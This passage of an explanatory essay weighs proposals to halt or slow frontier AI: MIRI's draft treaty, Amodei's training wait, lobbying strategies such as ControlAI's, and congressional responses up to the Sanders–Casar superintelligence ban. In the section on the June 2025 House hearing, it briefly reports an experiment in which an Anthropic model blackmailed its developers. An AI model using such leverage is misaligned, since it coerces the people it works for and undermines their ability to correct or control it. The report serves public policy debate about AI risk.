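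To enforce the ban, each country would create an agency that knew the relevant researchers and could punish offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because, by their estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be very hard to catch.

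The draft acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It defends this restriction as narrow, though probably fairly broad within AI. The restriction would end the careers of many people who have done nothing wrong, and the draft suggests paying some of them to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

The precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also mention the American export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. That example weakens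 their case, because the program PGP had spread strong encryption around the world from 1991 despite the rules. Many AI techniques would also fit in a file, which makes them difficult to contain.

The draft is most out of date on AI that does AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that governments need to impose a halt before such systems exist, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how people train them. In August 2025 they thought that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Since then, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is an imperfect measure of progress, but companies now use their models heavily to build the next ones.

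The research ban would cover experiments that AI agents run, but inspectors would have to recognise them, and an agent improving a training method can look much like one fixing a bank's software. The draft's lead author discussed how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* If governments adopted the draft now, they would need to supervise inference much more closely than the draft provides for.

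### Punishing violations and the risk of war

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The Council's need for consensus is a problem here too, since neither the United States nor China is likely to vote to find itself in violation.

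The draft also allows what it calls Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

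This is a more careful version of the air strikes that Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME*, and critics can make the same objection, that a treaty meant to save humanity could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that a state might attack anyway if it believed a rival was about to build superintelligence. With clear rules, everyone would know in advance what would provoke an attack, and the rules would limit how far it went. Abecassis, a co-author, has since presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a shared threat.

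The reply works best for a small country outside the agreement. The draft's examples are of this kind: the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. An American attack on a Chinese data centre could lead to nuclear war, even if both countries had signed the agreement. A country that never joined would not have promised restraint either. "Credible evidence" can also be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist.

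How much risk of war is acceptable depends on the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could reasonably accept some risk of war to stop it, but someone who puts the chance at 1% probably should not accept much. Scher and colleagues argue mainly from a figure of 10%, which they say is close to what many experts believe, and they point out that no nuclear regulator would accept such odds. But a regulator can close a reactor without threatening to bomb anyone, so the comparison leaves out the risk of war.

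### How the halt could end

The agreement would have no expiry date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might have to hold before governments lifted it, which could take decades. Alignment researchers would have been solving problems for years and would agree on which methods work. Governments would have strong controls against misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project would do the development. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

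None of these conditions is in the treaty text. The articles provide for a conference every three years and for amendments, which the Executive Council would have to approve by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore block an end to the halt, even after most experts thought ending it was safe. The consensus rule protects the halt from a government that loses patience, but it could also keep the halt in place after it no longer has a purpose. The draft includes no independent test that might persuade the holdout.

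A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

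The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all acquired nuclear weapons outside it. A halt on frontier AI training would have to do better, because if MIRI is right about superintelligence, even one such exception would make it fail.

### Power during a halt

The draft gives the United States and China a great deal of power over everyone else. They would decide who could run large computers, and they would inspect laboratories in other countries and keep track of researchers. Other members could recommend amendments, but the two governments could change the agreement on their own. An authoritarian government could also use the tracking of researchers as an excuse to watch people it disliked.

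Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct surveillance, and that narrow powers and shared control could reduce abuse.

This answer is somewhat persuasive, but it compares the halt with an outcome that might not happen. A government could limit what a company's leaders may do with a powerful AI without stopping all frontier training. The draft would be easier to defend if other countries had votes on the Executive Council from the start. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly, and left negotiators to decide who else should join.

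### A pause with a fixed end

Many people who would reject an open-ended halt might accept a pause of, say, five years. Scher and colleagues think such a pause could reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They prefer an open-ended halt because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and because leaders could end it early if the work went well.

Some alignment researchers reply that a short pause would be enough, since AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues agree this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but doubt that early AI systems would be both capable enough to solve alignment and safe enough to trust with it. They call the plan an irresponsible gamble.

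A pause that stopped only training could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, which is what a pause is supposed to prevent. If research continued and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after five years developers could do with one operation what takes 243 today. They would probably also have more chips. A useful pause would therefore need some of the draft's limits on research, or a gradual restart.

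The advantage of a fixed-term pause is that governments could agree to it without first agreeing on how hard alignment is, and they could renew it. The pause would end unless the United States and China agreed to continue it, while the ban in the draft would continue until they agreed to end it. The choice between the two should depend mostly on whether a person is more afraid of restarting too soon or of never restarting.

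### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants development to continue, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI's capabilities were advancing too fast for work on the risks to keep up. His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law's most unusual provision is a compulsory wait before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026, *AI*), citing Reuters, puts the wait at 60 to 90 days.

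Anthropic began with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers that delay long, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

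The 90-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one with less and less human help. It would slow that process but not stop it. If a company finished a new model every six months and could do no useful work on the next one during the wait, each cycle would take about nine months. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the company's older models.

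Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons. First, he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The draft would address this better than a halt in one country, because it would bind China too, but only if the inspections worked. Second, AI could bring great benefits, especially in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up some of them. Third, he believes people can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI already believes people can't build it safely, and this disagreement explains most of the difference between the two plans.

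Amodei's plan has a practical advantage, because the United States could begin without China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than that lead, although repeated waits could use it up. An American halt with no end date would outlast the lead, so MIRI insists on a global agreement.

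Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", though he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm.

The two plans are most alike where Amodei would let government or licensed testers block a training run. He also wants the law to set capability levels that a company may not pass unless its safety and security have improved to match. These rules would stop frontier training in the United States if the testers shared MIRI's opinion of alignment research, but would probably cause occasional delays if they shared Amodei's. The effect would depend mostly on who chose the testers and what evidence the testers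 accepted.

Both plans also need people to check what happens inside AI companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work there with the same access as employees, and MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Anthropic opposes a halt, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), its research institute said in June that it would help build the systems that "a credible slowdown or pause would require".

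## Blunt and moderate approaches to lawmakers

People who want governments to restrain AI have to decide how much of their view to tell legislators. A blunt campaigner says superintelligence will probably kill everyone and asks for a halt. A moderate asks for a policy such as a reporting rule or a safety test, which falls inside the *Overton window*, the range of policies that public figures can propose without losing credibility. Moderates hope small successes will earn them trust, and fear officials will stop listening to someone who talks about extinction. Blunt campaigners think officials will support only small remedies if they hear only about small problems.

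Campaigners can also combine the two approaches by describing the danger bluntly and then asking for something modest. ControlAI did this in Britain, so its results are weaker evidence for the blunt approach than they appear.

### Soares's case for courage

The best-known argument for bluntness is *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), which MIRI's president published a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if someone seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the listener treats the belief as shameful. He says speakers need not be ashamed, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have given similar warnings. He suspects that many people in policy mistake their own discomfort for evidence that an audience would react badly.

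He defines courage as naming the real problem, and he thinks people can do this politely. A campaigner can tell a senator that they don't have to agree and can still work together on other things. His examples of cowardice include someone who fears superintelligence but talks to officials about terrorists making bioweapons. He describes a dinner where he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, in a process that could start within three years.

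Soares's main policy example is SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules with real force. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance had said that it would protect the biggest companies from competition. Soares thinks the drafters invited these objections, which are objections to regulating an ordinary industry, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and listeners notice the mismatch. He admits that the veto fits his friend's explanation as well as his own.

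Soares therefore relies more on the early reception of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they asked declined to comment. The endorsers also committed themselves to very little. On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, who wrote that the book raises "an incredibly serious issue". Someone could agree with that and still oppose a halt. Soares reports that several members of Congress praised the book in private but that none would yet do so in public. His friend admitted that the endorsements had slightly changed their view of the Overton window, but pointed out that bluntness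 working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

The essay's critics on LessWrong mostly accepted that people should speak plainly. One objected to treating a claim as obvious when the listener finds it strange, because the listener then feels stupid or decides that the speaker is a fanatic. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend. Another reader pointed out that people can be courageous without sharing MIRI's conclusions. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller can say so and ask for a proportionately more modest policy. By this standard, moderates are cowardly only if they privately think the danger is greater than they tell officials.

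### Shlegeris's case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies can use systems they don't fully trust. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he argues that making modest requests helps a person think clearly, though he does not claim that such requests work better on politicians. He spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt cheap safety measures. They know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs, and he expects to learn from them. He can also see whether they do what he asked.

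Campaigners for radical change, by contrast, mostly address officials and members of the public who know little about AI and have little time for it. Shlegeris thinks these campaigners face less pressure to be accurate and more to be memorable. In his experience, many of them become careless and repeat slogans like soldiers for their side. He finds it bizarre that LessWrong users, who are usually alert to how activism affects people's thinking, paid so little attention to the problem when they became activists themselves. His complaint closely resembles the one in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, and Little and Nunnari's experiment with assigned sides gives it some support.

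Shlegeris says that the advantage is no strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy, and that he is excited about many radical projects. He agrees that moderates can become too friendly with the companies. He also admits that he has mostly equated being a moderate with working with company staff. He thinks that people who lobby for a minor change in how a government department works get many of the same benefits, because officials know their own institutions well, but that those who lobby a busy legislator for a modest AI law probably get fewer.

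Yudkowsky replied that moderates had been badly wrong. He cited two reports from Open Philanthropy, one with a median forecast of about 2050 for AGI and one with a 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In his view, people who want to seem reasonable end up choosing beliefs that sound reasonable. Other users showed that he had misdescribed part of the second report, and he accepted the correction. One user drew a distinction he had missed between moderate beliefs and moderate strategies. This user held many political opinions outside the Overton window but still voted for whichever ordinary candidate seemed less bad. Another user would credit Yudkowsky for correct predictions but not for insisting afterwards that the answers had been obvious.

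One commenter raised a more damaging objection to Shlegeris, noting that nearly all the advantages he cites apply even more strongly to physicists, who also have expert audiences and get quick corrections. Nobody would take this as a reason to work on physics instead of AI risk. Company engineers may judge an argument better than a member of Parliament can, but they can't pass a law or sign a treaty. If only governments can prevent the disaster, campaigners have to talk to people who know less about AI and find another way to check their own reasoning.

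### Congressional staff in 2023

An early attempt at persuasion in Washington used a fairly moderate pitch. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath, 2023) describes the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June of that year. Akash worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published its one-sentence statement on extinction while he was in Washington. Before he went, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most said such meetings seemed important and neglected but were unsure how to do them well, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. The vast majority of the people he asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

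Akash sent a short email to a long list of technology policy staff and was impressed by how many replied. In the meetings he talked about "global security risks" and his ideas for licensing advanced AI. He mentioned that people could lose control of AI, but only as one item in a longer list. He had expected staffers to laugh at talk of extinction, but most had no firm opinion, and some said they were already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He later thought he should have emphasised loss of control more.

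Staffers often agreed that the risk was serious and said they were glad someone was working on it, but most did nothing about it and returned to their many other priorities. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing an AI bill or helping to lead someone else's. Akash met about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. He believed that finding them was the trip's main achievement, and he introduced several to the founder of the Center for AI Policy. Many staffers asked whether he had a draft bill, and he did not. On another trip, he would bring one, along with a one-page summary and business cards.

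Akash also found that the AI safety community in Washington discouraged newcomers from saying what they really believed. He thought this had slowed new policy work considerably, though he accepted that some established people would lose influence if they were completely direct.

A commenter criticised the account for never mentioning congressional committees or their chairs, who have much of the power to decide which bills advance. The least powerful offices are the easiest to get into, and part of a staffer's job is to make visitors feel heard. A count of meetings gives a junior aide the same weight as a committee chair, so Akash's four allies are a better measure of his success than his 50 to 70 meetings.

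### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

ControlAI made the same kind of approach to British lawmakers, but it spoke openly about extinction and ended each meeting with a request whose results it could count. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, describes its method. She began by looking for lawmakers interested in AI. This was slow, so she emailed others as well and kept writing until they answered. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting. A briefing took about 45 minutes, and afterwards she asked for an introduction to a colleague.

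García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used chatbots for small tasks. One staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She therefore starts by handing over the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, rather than claiming herself that AI could cause extinction and having to prove it. Lawmakers see the names of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, and want to know what worries these people. She then explains that developers train AI systems without understanding how they work inside. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that their products are safe. One lawmaker assured her that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. She recommends asking people who say this whether boards always prevent harm.

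Some of this advice comes from the rationalists. García Martínez quotes an old LessWrong essay in which Yudkowsky tells writers to start from what their audience already accepts. She wants an argument that a politician can remember and repeat to a voter.

At the end she asks the lawmaker to support a four-sentence statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that specialised AI brings benefits while superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It also calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" although the staffers and MPs who first saw the draft told it that nobody would sign anything containing the word, as García Martínez recalls in a 2026 sequel, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on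 the threat*.

An early tally of the campaign was 60 meetings and 20 signatures, or one signature for every three meetings. Later counts are much higher. The fullest is in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI.

| Date | Lawmakers or meetings | British lawmakers signed up | Reported by |
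|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers briefed | About a third of those briefed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | Over 140 briefings | Over 100 | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | lgonza |

About three people did this work full-time. By May 2026, 48.5% of the lawmakers who had a meeting and were not already supporters had signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce roughly 80 signatures, so 40 or more lawmakers probably signed without a meeting, for example by email. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to them.

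The group has since used the method abroad. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period.

### What a signature shows

The British campaign is good evidence that politicians will listen to a blunt description of the danger. It did not test how they would respond to a blunt demand, because the statement does not ask for a halt. The British government had already promised binding regulation, so lawmakers who signed were repeating what experts had said and asking ministers to keep their word. ControlAI concentrated on the case for prohibiting superintelligence only later, once lawmakers understood the issue better.

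Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) asked her what success would look like. She wanted superintelligence formally recognised as a security threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. MIRI could welcome the recognition and guardrails, but the investment might add another competitor to the race. At the end of July, Ahmed still put the number of supporters at more than 125, so it had probably grown little since May.

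To judge whether ControlAI's total of 125 lawmakers is impressive, lgonza compared it with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI had gained about 94 lawmakers a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, had gained 87 in its first year, with well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. But the People's Pledge counted only members of the House of Commons, while ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the other 93 sit in the House of Lords, which is unelected. That leaves around 47 MPs, about 7% of the Commons, gained at a rate of roughly 35 a year.

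The rate also depends on when the campaign began. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, but ControlAI says its systematic briefings began in November, and García Martínez says September. Counting from September would reduce the yearly rate from 94 to 75.

A signature does not show how a lawmaker would vote if their party opposed a bill. The campaigners acknowledge this, and point to two House of Lords debates and a proposed amendment as further progress. They also acknowledge that news coverage of AI might have made some lawmakers concerned without a briefing. ControlAI mostly met ordinary members rather than ministers. From late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza found at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is incomplete because nobody publishes a list of MPs' meetings. Access to ministers still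 matters, because a British government with a majority can usually defeat an amendment it dislikes.

No one has compared the two approaches directly. The American and British meetings show that fear of ridicule was exaggerated, but they don't show which approach produces laws. To find out, campaigners could give a blunt briefing to a random half of the offices that agree to meet them and a moderate one to the rest, then record which lawmakers ask questions in Parliament, sponsor bills or vote for them.

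### Whether politics requires dishonesty

Many rationalists stayed away from politics because they expected it to require lying, or at least keeping quiet about awkward facts. Soares says people regularly tell him that he is an idealist who refuses to admit that honesty has drawbacks. García Martínez's experience supports him in opposing outright lies. She expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need very different treatment, but found that their backgrounds mattered more than their parties. She advises against ever changing the message to please one side, since people soon notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the speaker.

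Selective silence is harder to avoid. Akash did not lie when he put loss of control in the middle of a list, but his listeners may have left with the wrong idea of what worried him most. A lawmaker who signed ControlAI's statement about regulation might also feel misled after learning that the group wanted a prohibition. ControlAI can answer that it does not hide this goal, which is now at the top of its home page.

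In December 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon proposed a way for rationalists to take part in politics without lowering their standards. He wanted a political bloc, a lasting network of donors and voters powerful enough to influence elections, whose members could trust what they heard from one another. He thought the main obstacle was what he called mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend their allies and never repeat anything damaging about them. The people who know whether a politician keeps promises are often the politician's friends or are afraid of revenge, so outsiders hear only praise and can't tell what is missing.

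Raemon's main remedy was to have some people rally donors and others investigate the candidates and the bloc itself. The investigators would work as individuals, because colleagues in an organisation feel pressure to protect its reputation. They would look for evidence that is hard to fake. Few candidates have passed an AI safety bill against opposition, so doing so is stronger evidence than saying they care about the issue. Raemon also suggested prediction markets, where people bet on whether a candidate will keep particular promises. He wanted to keep the rallying off LessWrong, where members could argue that a candidate would do good or harm but not try to shame others into agreeing.

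He was willing to accept some secrecy. Over the previous year, organisers had persuaded hundreds of people to donate to candidates. They did this mostly through private documents and direct messages, because rivals who learned of a plan could work against it. Under his proposal, investigators could keep their findings private during a campaign but would publish them afterwards. Donors would still have to decide whether to give before outsiders could check the findings.

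One commenter asked who would investigate the investigators. Raemon answered that readers would check their published work and that almost anyone could become an investigator. He had no complete answer to the risk that a politician might sue for libel. Another commenter doubted that people who agreed about AI could stay together when they disagreed about everything else, and gave the example of Scott Wiener, the California Democrat who wrote SB 1047. Many people would refuse to strengthen him whatever his record on AI, and many of his supporters would refuse to fund a Republican with the same record. Someone else thought the standards were good but that nobody could keep to them and still achieve anything in today's politics.

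### Donations to Alex Bores

Raemon's proposal grew out of his own donations. In 2022 he gave money to Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost. He felt uneasy about it because the main argument he had heard for Flynn was that he belonged to the movement. He was much more confident about giving $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, so donors could judge him by something he had done. Raemon said Bores's fundraising brought in a surprisingly large amount.

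The AI industry spent far more than a few hundred private donors could. Much of its money went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. One of them, Leading the Future, spent $7.6 million against Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The group said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Other groups, partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $10 million to help Bores, and an Anthropic investor promised another $3.5 million.

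Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that, with 94% of the scanners counted, Bores had 35.0% of the vote and Micah Lasher, another state legislator, had 39.0%.

Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other politicians from regulating AI, and his defeat may have that effect. But more AI money was spent for him than against him, so hostile spending alone doesn't explain the result. It is also impossible to say how he would have done without the LessWrong donors.

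The race also put rationalists who want a halt on the same side as Anthropic, which opposes one. They could agree on Bores because the RAISE Act lets companies continue frontier training. A candidate who called for a halt would probably not have received the $10 million.

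## How lawmakers and governments responded

The day after *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay in March 2023, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised it at the White House press briefing. He quoted the prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, then said the administration was already working on AI's risks. She did not discuss the ban Yudkowsky wanted.

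Governments reacted differently two months later, when Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the warning very carefully. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. The famous names probably helped, but the statement also called only for treating the danger as a priority, whereas Yudkowsky had asked governments to risk war.

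### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025, weeks after the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027*, Vice President J.D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

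This is one of the clearest cases of a rationalist document reaching someone with real power, but it did not lead him to advocate a pause. The scenario may even have strengthened his worry about China, since much of its plot depends on China stealing an American model and the American lead shrinking.

### The House hearing of June 2025

A month later, members of Congress discussed superintelligence at length in a hearing about competition with China. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), begins with the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, describing a new Cold War centred on AI. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said nobody should release American or Chinese AGI until they knew it was safe. He was working on a bill, the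 AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Such a law would need a way to check whether a system was aligned, which researchers do not yet have.

One of the three witnesses, Mark Beall, had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee the United States was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win, partly through deregulation and faster military use of AI. The second was towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure how likely that was. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he said, the United States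 should consider a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risk.

Another witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, warned that America could lose to China if it let its fears slow it down. Beall's distinction is a partial answer to him, because speed helps in the first race but does not help a country that builds something it can't control. But both races involve the same companies, chips and models, so a government can't easily speed up in one and slow down in the other.

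Several members discussed the second race. According to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an edition of Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter, Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether a country might lose control of an AI that the whole world would then have to contain. Republican Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably scared many of his colleagues. Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research. Democrat Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

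Transformer thought lawmakers would not have spoken this way a few months earlier, but admitted its optimism might be wishful thinking. That week, the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A few days later, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but many were defending their states' right to pass ordinary laws, such as those protecting children and musicians.

No one from MIRI or another rationalist organisation testified. The third witness was Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the Republican Neal Dunn's example of an AI behaving badly was an experiment in which Anthropic's own model had blackmailed its developers. Beall based his warning on the public warnings of Nobel and Turing Award winners. The idea of losing control of a superintelligence had reached Congress partly through the rationalists' early writing, but by 2025 members could hear it from a former Pentagon official,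 with evidence from an AI company.

### Former officials and the book

Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared that September with endorsements from several people who had worked on national security. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on arms control, found its case compelling and called for governments to act together. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Joint AI Center, did not expect AI's present course to lead to extinction. But he wrote that this might be a failure of his imagination, and that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

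Shanahan's endorsement is more informative than Wolfsthal's because it shows that someone can reject the book's prediction and still take its policies seriously. But both men had left government, so they did not need a president's approval or anyone's vote, unlike the members of Congress who praised the book privately.

### What members of Congress had said by January 2026

In January 2026 a LessWrong user had AI models survey the public statements of every member of Congress to find out how far such concerns had spread. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for what each member had said about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the results and scored each member on how seriously they took the prospect of AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China determined their views. The user compared these scores with an existing measure of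 how liberal or conservative each member was. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The user named ten Democrats, ten Republicans, and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The user judged that nine of the Democrats and four of the Republicans were concerned about safety to some degree, while the other six Republicans were mainly worried about losing to China. Across Congress, the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only in terms of China.

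Three of the most worried members had studied science or computing. Bill Foster had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu had a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was taking a master's in machine learning at 75. Beyer said he could not ignore the warnings of people like Hinton even if the chance of disaster was one in a thousand.

The survey is useful but imprecise. Politicians' public statements do not always match their beliefs, and someone who has said nothing may be worried or may not have thought about AI. The user checked the quotations in the post and found few errors, but admitted that scores from a language model are noisy. Some classifications relied on very little evidence. The user counted Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, as possibly concerned about safety because he had recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023. So few members were counted as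 worried that changing a few scores could alter the difference between the parties.

The user was troubled by that difference and repeated the slogan "politics is the mind-killer", fearing that useful debate would become even harder if AI safety became partisan. This fear is reasonable under Kahan's account of motivated reasoning.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

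Sanders and Casar presented the bill itself on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would end once the department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

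A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

The bill resembles MIRI's draft agreement but differs in two important ways. MIRI wants an international halt to frontier training until governments agree to lift it. Sanders and Casar would permanently ban only superintelligence and systems close to it, and would let other advanced development resume under the new rules. Their pause would also begin in the United States without waiting for China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The objection is serious because setting up a department and writing its rules could easily take longer than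 the American lead, which MIRI's researchers put at around six months.

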